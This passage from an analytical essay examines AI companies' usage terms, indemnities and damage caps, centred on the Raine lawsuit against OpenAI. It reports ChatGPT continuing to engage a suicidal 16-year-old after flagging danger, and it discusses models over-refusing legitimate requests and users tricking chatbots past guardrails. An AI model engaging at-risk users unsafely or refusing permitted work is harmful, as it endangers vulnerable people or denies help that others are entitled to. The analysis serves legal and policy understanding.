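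The clauses have more effect together than separately. Devin Rose disputes $90 in renewal charges. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover that, so if a user cannot join a class action, the company will probably keep the money. Seven tools had a fixed cap on damages, ranging from $50 to $500.

Newman and Sawicki worry most about terms that make users indemnify the provider against copyright claims. Suppose a user innocently asks for ten pictures that turn out to infringe copyright, and a jury awards the copyright owner $30,000 for each. The provider could demand the $300,000 from the user. Only two of the 86 tools promised ordinary users any protection in return. Newman and Sawicki accept that companies have little reason to bankrupt their own customers, but if a provider went bankrupt, the trustee collecting money for its creditors might pursue the customers.

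They recommend that lawmakers void the most one-sided clauses and fine companies that keep using them. They think fines are necessary because people obey clauses that no court would enforce. California has refused to enforce most bans on working for a competitor since 1872, yet employers there still put them in contracts and workers still take them seriously. A family that reads a $100 cap in OpenAI's terms might likewise never call a lawyer.

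### Do usage rules mainly move liability?

These figures seem to support the cynical view that companies write usage policies to shift blame rather than to prevent misuse. Of the 75 indemnities, 64 apply when the user breaks the terms. In those contracts, each additional use the developer forbids is another way for a user to end up owing it money.

But most companies don't need a list of forbidden uses to protect themselves from liability. Sixty of the 75 indemnities apply to any use of the service, so a user who follows the policy can owe as much as one who breaks it. The bans on negligence claims and the caps on damages don't depend on the user's conduct either. A company that cared only about liability could keep those clauses and delete its usage policy. It would have no reason to build filters based on the policy or to ban millions of accounts for breaking it.

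It is more useful to ask this question about each rule separately, by looking at how the company enforces it. OpenAI did have a control for self-harm, although it failed. ChatGPT directed Adam to a hotline and, if the complaint is right, other software flagged his messages. OpenAI did much less to enforce the rule on parental consent. In the months when Adam was using ChatGPT, it did not verify users' ages or ask parents to confirm their consent, and it introduced parental controls only after his parents had sued. During those months, the consent rule could do little except inform the few people who read it and give OpenAI an argument to use later.

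### Relying on a rule that many people break

In October 2025, a month before it answered the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them were probably looking for help, which no sensible reading of the policy forbids. Given these figures, OpenAI is unlikely to have been surprised that people at risk of suicide talked to ChatGPT about it.

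Under California law, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI seems to have used the phrase "unforeseeable use" with this test in mind. But a company that forbids a use in writing has plainly foreseen it, so the ban on self-harm is evidence against OpenAI on foreseeability.

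A user's conduct can still reduce what the company pays, because California juries divide responsibility by percentage. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and found the user 20 per cent responsible, the company would owe $8 million. Jurors compare a child's behaviour with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age. They can do this without any usage terms, and terms the user never read add little to their judgement.

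ChatGPT's hundred or more messages to Adam about getting help are better evidence for OpenAI than its usage terms, because Adam saw the messages. But they also help his parents' case. Each one shows that ChatGPT had detected a possible danger, so the parents can ask why it kept answering.

### The case for holding users responsible

PC Gamer called it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence in Raine on its terms of service. The same argument is quite reasonable in other cases, such as when a phisher gets a chatbot to write an email by claiming to work in human resources. He has lied, and he knows far more about the fraud than the developer does. If the employee whose wages he stole could recover everything from the developer, a company he deceived would be paying for his crime. An indemnity that makes him repay the developer is fair, though he is unlikely to have the money.

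Newman and Sawicki criticise these contracts harshly, but they make a similar concession about copyright. They write that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user deliberately evades its guardrails.

Honest users also have an interest in this, because if developers had to pay whenever somebody tricked a model, they would have to treat every story as a possible trick. Models would refuse to help a novelist writing about a suicide, and might refuse a nurse or a bereaved father trying to understand what had happened. People who lie to a chatbot make it harder for everyone else to get a direct answer, and it seems right that the law should count that against them.

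The argument works best when the user is an adult who understands the rule and harms someone else by breaking it. Adam was 16, and the rule on self-harm was supposed to protect Adam himself. Someone in a suicidal crisis is also badly placed to weigh the consequences of breaking a company's terms. The defence can therefore be fair against Harwood, if he did what xAI alleges, but unfair against the Raines, even though both cases involve a user getting around a filter.

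### The incentive to build controls

A defence based on usage terms can weaken a developer's financial reason to build controls against misuse. Suppose a control would cost $5 million a year and prevent ten harms a year, each of which would otherwise lead to a successful claim for $1 million. Building it would save the developer $5 million a year overall. If the developer's terms would defeat eight of the ten claims anyway, the control would save only $2 million in claims, less than it costs, and a company that weighs it only against legal costs would not build it. The harms would continue, and the victims would bear most of the cost.

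The result changes if courts accept the defence only from a company that has made a reasonable effort to enforce its rule, because the developer then has to build the control to use the defence. Under that approach, OpenAI could not rely on the consent rule for any period when it did nothing to check consent, but it could rely on the rule later against an adult who got past a serious age check using someone else's identity card.

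Courts would have to be careful about what counts as knowledge. The 377 flags are among the parents' best evidence, and they exist because OpenAI was scanning for self-harm. If companies were liable only for dangers they had actually noticed, the legally safest course would be to stop scanning. Negligence law partly avoids this problem by holding companies to what a reasonable company would have noticed.

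Lawsuits can also lead to new controls before any judge rules. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued and launched them at the end of September 2025, two months before it cited the consent rule in court. Bad publicity may have mattered more than the fear of damages, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.
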